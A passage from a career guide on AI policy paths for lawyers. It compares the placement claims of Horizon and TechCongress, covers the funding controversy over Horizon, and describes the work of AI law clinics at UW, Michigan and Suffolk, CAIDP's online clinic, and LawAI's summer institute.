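In its 2027 call, Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. It gave the same figure in 2025, when it also said that 100% had gone into either such roles or graduate programs, a figure the 2027 call leaves out.

Horizon doesn't say how soon after the fellowship it checks where alumni work, or which jobs it counts as policy. Think tank jobs probably count. The percentage is also based on a small number of people, since Horizon described its alumni in 2025 as "dozens".

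Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a review for donors written when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, examined whether the fellowship changes careers. Its researchers interviewed several current and former fellows, who all said Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge still thought it was too early to judge the effect with confidence. That seems right, because people who have just received a salary and a good job from a program are likely to credit it, and interviews with several of them can't replace a comparison group.

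TechCongress uses a narrower measure, counting only fellows who became full-time congressional staff. By the end of 2025, 35 of its 130 fellows (27%) had done so, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). Five of them were among the 14 congressional fellows of 2025 (36%). Toma was not one of the five. The other 30 were earlier fellows, so the total may include people who have since left Congress.

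Four of those five took jobs with the member or committee that had hosted them. The fifth, Connor Sandagata, moved from Senator Mike Rounds's office to Senator Cynthia Lummis's. A fellow who wants to stay in Congress should therefore choose an office partly based on whether it is likely to have a vacancy in the fall.

TechCongress's 27% and Horizon's 90% are not directly comparable because they count different kinds of jobs. TechCongress says that about a third of its former fellows stay in government, a third go to civil society groups or think tanks, and a third return to industry in more policy-oriented jobs. Counting the think tank and civil society jobs as policy work would raise its rate to about two-thirds, and counting the industry jobs as well would bring it close to 100%. Horizon's rate would presumably fall if it counted only government jobs. Neither organization reports results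 for lawyers separately.

### Who pays the fellows

In both programs an outside organization pays people who work inside the government. The legal basis seems to depend on the branch. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies bring in people from certain nonprofits. Its definition of a federal agency covers executive agencies, courts and a few legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress, but doesn't name the offices of members of Congress or committees. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cites the act for fellows in both Congress and the administration, which is probably right only for the administration.

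Congressional fellows probably work under House and Senate ethics rules. TechCongress tells its fellows to follow both sets and refers them to a page of the House Ethics Manual. The rules it lists include limits on gifts and on payment for speeches and articles, and some fellows may have to file a financial disclosure. TechCongress also makes every fellow sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest. It asks about past, current and future paid work, consultancies and board seats, and considers a partner's finances. A lawyer who plans to return to a firm with AI companies as clients should raise this before accepting a place.

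The dispute over Horizon concerns its donors. According to the Washington Examiner, its first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Good Ventures, the couple's other nonprofit, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible with limited resources. Many effective altruists think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and many support limits on selling advanced chips to China.

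Some Horizon fellows have worked on those limits. One supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 that would give American buyers priority for top chips. Banks's office did not reply when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had played a part in the bill.

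Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows may help write rules in which their funders have a stake. He described it as the AI industry placing its staff in Congress. That description doesn't fit very well, because the funders' stake looks more ideological than commercial. Moskovitz made his fortune in technology, but export controls cost chipmakers sales. Stretton's conflict-of-interest objection still applies, because a donor with strong views can distort policy as much as one with a financial interest.

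Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology and has many donors, and that hosts direct all the fellows' work. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which gives some support to Horizon's reply. The paper also reported that some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

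This reply addresses the charge that donors instruct fellows, for which there is no public evidence. It is a weaker answer to the concern that donors can influence policy without instructing anyone. By paying for AI and biotechnology specialists, donors give busy offices free help on the subjects the donors care about most, and an office may then do more on those subjects than it otherwise would. Horizon also chooses and trains the fellows before any host meets them. In 2025 it said the training included "AI and biosecurity policy debates". The 2027 call omits that phrase and mentions only government mechanics and applied skills. Horizon may have changed the course or only the description.

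TechCongress has stricter funding rules. It says it takes no corporate money, gets no more than 20% of its budget from any one funder, and gives funders no say in choosing fellows or offices. A cap like this makes it easier for a program to refuse a donor's request, but several donors with similar views could still pay for most of the work. Applicants who care about independence should therefore also look at the full list of funders.

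## Law-school clinics, courses and short institutes

Law students can also get experience in AI policy by taking a clinic for course credit. Among clinics that advertise AI law and policy, some work on the rules for AI and others build AI tools for courts and legal aid offices, so students should check what a clinic does before they apply.

### How a clinic works

According to UW Law's *Clinical Law Program*, the University of Washington's Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic is open in 2026–27 to second- and third-year JD students and to students in the LLM, a one-year postgraduate law degree. Applicants don't need a technical background. The clinic looks for interest in technology policy and the ability to contribute to group projects, and it may interview candidates. It recommends but doesn't require courses such as administrative law, legislation and privacy.

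Students earn four credits a quarter for three quarters, a total of 12, which equals about eight semester credits. They can leave after one quarter, but the clinic strongly urges them to stay for all three because policy projects need continuity. The school lists about 15 places on its clinic page and 8 to 12 in its course catalog.

According to UW Law's *Technology Law And Public Policy Clinic*, students in the clinic may draft bills, comment on proposals or write amicus briefs, in which an outsider to a lawsuit advises the court. Their clients are government bodies, consumer groups and other nonprofits. A faculty member supervises the work and teaches legislative procedure, drafting and professional responsibility. Students get credit or no credit instead of a grade.

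### Research for Washington's AI task force

In 2024 the Washington legislature created a task force to study AI and recommend legislation. The state Attorney General's Office, which ran the task force, asked the clinic for background research. Eight students took part under the clinic's director, Jevan Hutson. They read hundreds of documents, according to UW Law. One student summarized federal, state and some local civil rights laws and how agencies and courts enforce them. Another built a spreadsheet of state AI bills that had passed, been vetoed or stalled in committee. A third looked at how the United States could adopt other countries' approaches, and others collected examples of harm, such as wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors.

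Some of this research seems to have gone into the *Inaugural Report of the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024). Its fourth appendix is a 14-page survey of AI legislation in the United States and abroad, and the appendix's first footnote thanks the clinic's students and faculty for their "invaluable research assistance". The office doesn't say which passages rely on student work, but the bill spreadsheet and the international research most closely match the appendix.

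A law followed the report, but it probably owed little to the students. The report's only recommendation concerned AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Washington had already criminalized such images if they showed an identifiable child, and the task force wanted to drop that condition because it made the law harder to enforce. A bill to do so passed the state senate in 2025 but stalled in a House committee, according to the Washington State AI Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025). By July 2026 lawmakers had enacted a measure on the subject. UW Law's account of the students' research doesn't mention it.

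The task force made 11 recommendations over its two years. Lawmakers introduced bills on eight of them and enacted four in whole or in part, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office (2026). The other three laws cover companion chatbots, health insurers' use of AI to decide whether to approve treatment, and police disclosure of AI use. The students kept working for the task force through the 2024–25 school year, so they may have contributed to some of these laws, but the public record doesn't show it.

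The students' survey of other states' laws was probably most relevant to the broader proposals, which failed. One would have regulated AI in high-stakes decisions such as hiring, as Colorado and several other states had done. Another would have made developers disclose their training data, as California does. GeekWire's *As Washington state's AI task force winds down* (2026) quotes Yuki Ishizuka, technology policy manager at the Attorney General's Office, who said broad governance bills are harder to connect with harm to people. The technology industry also opposed the bills, partly because of the cost of complying with different rules in each state.

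According to UW Law's *Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic*, the clinic's students earlier drafted legislation that led to the state's Office of Privacy and Data Security and helped amend Seattle's surveillance ordinance. The clinic's other projects for 2024–25 included public records requests to find out whether Washington police use purported emotion-recognition software.

The work is good preparation for a job in a legislature, an agency or an attorney general's office, where junior lawyers often have to find out quickly what other states have done. One such employer nearby is the Attorney General's Office, which is setting up a technology policy team under Ishizuka now that the task force has finished. A clinic memo could also support an application to Horizon.

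### Building tools at Michigan

Students in the University of Michigan's AI Law and Policy Clinic build software, despite the clinic's name. They earn five graded credits, which can count toward either the law school's professional responsibility requirement or its practical experience requirement, but not both.

Twenty students formed eight teams in spring 2026 and worked with courts, legal aid organizations and other nonprofits. Each team looked for a point where people without lawyers get stuck and built a prototype to help them. Michigan Law describes several of the results.

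One team worked with the family division of a court in Kent County, where thousands of parents without lawyers file incomplete requests for parenting time each year. The students watched hearings and built a web tool in which a parent answers questions about topics such as holidays, transportation and snow days. The parent also works through the 12 factors Michigan uses to judge a child's best interests, and the tool produces a schedule ready for the court. A chatbot explains legal terms. The judge who worked with the team said he hoped to keep improving the tool with the clinic.

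Another team made a multilingual tool that helps parents at risk of immigration detention complete a form letting another adult care for their children. A third worked with the Genesee County Legal Resource Center on a tool for guardianship forms, which usually take a paralegal about an hour with each person. The center plans to use the tool. Most class projects don't get that far, though the plan doesn't yet show that the prototype works for the public.

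The students acknowledged that people might treat the tools' output as legal advice. Regulators have to consider the same risk, so trying to design around it teaches students something useful for governance. But the clinic mainly prepares students for legal aid, court administration and legal technology companies. Its students don't seem to have drafted any rules or advised anyone who makes them. The prototype could help a candidate show TechCongress that they can explain technology, but it probably wouldn't meet the program's technical requirement by itself.

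Suffolk University in Boston has a similar clinic. Its clients include the Massachusetts Appeals Court, the state's public defenders and a district attorney's office, according to Suffolk Law's *2025-2026 Law School Catalog*. In one case, a tenant used Suffolk's tools to ask a court to halt an eviction while a constable was removing the family's belongings. The court agreed, and the tenant got the property back.

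A clinic with a government client may not work on policy, so it is more useful to ask what its students handed over at the end of last year. A memo, comment or bill draft suggests a policy clinic, and an app suggests a legal technology clinic.

### Clinics for advocacy and legislative drafting

New York University's clinic represents individuals, nonprofits and consumer groups on questions such as privacy, free speech and intellectual property. NYU Law's *Technology Law and Policy Clinic* lists up to 12 places for second- and third-year students, who earn six credits in the fall semester and need no prerequisites. In spring 2026, Temple University in Philadelphia offered a clinic on getting redress for people harmed by data-driven tools, according to Temple Law's *Tech Justice Clinic & Seminar*. Both clinics cover more than AI, but they teach students to argue for the people a technology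 affects, which is a large part of the work at an advocacy group.

Students who want to write laws may get more from a legislation clinic, even one without "technology" in its name. At UC Law San Francisco, the Legislation Clinic let third-year student Alisha Parikh draft bills and analyze policy at California's Office of Legislative Counsel, which writes bills for the state's legislators. She planned to use those skills in privacy and AI regulation, according to UC Law SF's *Drafting Legislation and Interpreting Statutes Prepares 3L Alisha Parikh for a Career* (2025). This work may appeal to aspiring AI lawyers because California passes a lot of AI legislation, and a badly worded definition can change which companies a law covers.

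Getting a bill passed can take longer than a clinic lasts. UCLA Law's *Clinic Highlights* (2025) describes three students who helped draft a California law on carbon dioxide pipelines. Two of them had to keep working on it through several legislative sessions before the governor signed it. A student who spends one semester on an AI bill should expect to finish only a draft.

### The Center for AI and Digital Policy's clinic

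The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit, runs a free online AI Policy Clinic that is open to people outside law schools. It is still active, and its fall 2026 group was due to graduate on November 30. CAIDP's *AI Policy Clinics* estimates the work at six hours a week, including a lecture and a small-group discussion on Zoom. To earn a certificate, participants complete written policy work, pass a 50-question multiple-choice test and sign a statement of professional ethics. Their research goes into CAIDP's index of national AI policies, whereas students in a law-school clinic work for an outside client.

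Both undergraduates and graduate students can apply, and CAIDP particularly encourages applicants from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, according to UMass (2025). The most recent acceptance rate CAIDP reported was 34%, in July 2025, which makes it far easier to get into than LawAI's or GovAI's fellowships.

Participants who pass the basic and advanced tests with at least 90% can join a Legal Group that works on US policy. CAIDP's rules reserve this group for law students and recent law graduates, but it doesn't seem to apply them strictly. CAIDP's *Spring 2026 Research Group* lists 12 members for summer 2026, including only two law students and seven undergraduates. A law student looking for close legal supervision would probably do better in a law-school clinic. CAIDP is more useful for a first look at the field, or for students whose school has no clinic of this kind.

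CAIDP had 1,407 graduates by January 2026, including 449 who finished in the previous year. It reports 62 completed externships since the program began, about one for every 23 graduates. It doesn't say how many graduates found jobs in AI policy.

### Courses

Courses take less time than clinics, but their titles can be just as confusing. Michigan Law's featured AI courses include "Editing, Advocacy, and AI" and "Emerging Technologies and the Law." Judging by the titles, the first teaches lawyers to use AI and the second is closer to regulation, so the number of AI courses a school offers is a poor guide to how much AI governance it teaches.

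Cheong's syllabus for a University of Washington seminar covers the law on free speech, privacy and liability for online content, and applies it to social media, generative AI and mixed reality. It compares laws from several jurisdictions, including the EU's AI Act and data protection rules. The course is a useful start for someone interested in the most capable models, but much of it is older internet law.

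UC Law San Francisco offers a Law and AI Certificate through LexLab, its law and technology program. In March 2026, a law firm partner and a company's public policy director led a session on Colorado's AI law, according to UC Law SF's *LexLab Program Prepares Lawyers for the Frontlines of AI Policy and Practice* (2026). Colorado replaced that law with a milder one the same spring. Students would still have learned how a state can regulate high-risk AI, but the details of the law they studied would soon have been out of date.

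The University of California's technology research institute CITRIS runs a course that comes closer to a clinic. Advocacy groups coach students for several months on issues before the state legislature, and the students then present their work in Sacramento. The course covers technology's harms and the industry's lobbying strategies. CITRIS expected to repeat it in fall 2026.

### LawAI's short gatherings

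LawAI also holds events for people who want to meet others in the field before committing to a fellowship. Its Summer Institute on Law and AI is for US lawyers, law students and academics, including those who know little about AI. The 2026 institute ran from the evening of July 15 to the morning of July 18, which left two full days, though LawAI calls it a four-day event. About 90 people were expected in Warrenton, Virginia. LawAI paid for eligible flights, accommodation and meals, according to its *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026*.

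The program included talks on liability and insurance, the regulation of computing power, and what existing institutions can do about AI. Participants could also give short talks on their own work and get comments. Speakers in 2025 included Turing Award-winning AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and a former National Security Council official who had worked on export controls. Applications for 2026 closed on May 8, so early spring is a good time to start looking for the 2027 call.

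The Cambridge Forum on Law and AI, the European counterpart, brought together students, professionals and academics for four days in 2025 to discuss the EU's AI laws. The format was much the same, and one participant said the program concentrated on two or three current issues. LawAI doesn't say in its annual report how many people attended the forum or whether they had to pay, but it reports more than 200 participants across its three 2025 events. The third was a two-day workshop on law-following AI.

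A lawyer who attends one of these events is more likely to come away with a research idea or a future mentor than with a strong résumé line, and a practicing lawyer needs only a few days of leave to attend. Horizon's part-time Career Accelerator is a better fit for lawyers who want continuing support while they keep their jobs.

### What schools publish about results

Law schools describe what students do in clinics in detail but publish very little about what they do afterward. UW Law quotes a former student who still uses skills from the clinic in legal practice, but doesn't say how many alumni work in technology policy. Michigan's clinic is too new to have much of a record. CITRIS reports that several students felt more likely to pursue public service after its course, but these students had chosen the course and were describing their intentions just after finishing it. LawAI's evidence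 for its events consists of favorable comments from participants.

American law schools' general employment reports don't show how many graduates go into AI governance, because the American Bar Association's standard format has no category for it. The format sorts jobs by type of employer and by whether they require bar admission or only benefit from a JD. A graduate who joins an attorney general's technology team counts as a government employee, like a prosecutor, and one who writes AI policy for a company counts as a business employee. Applicants can ask a clinic's director where students from the last two or three classes went to work.
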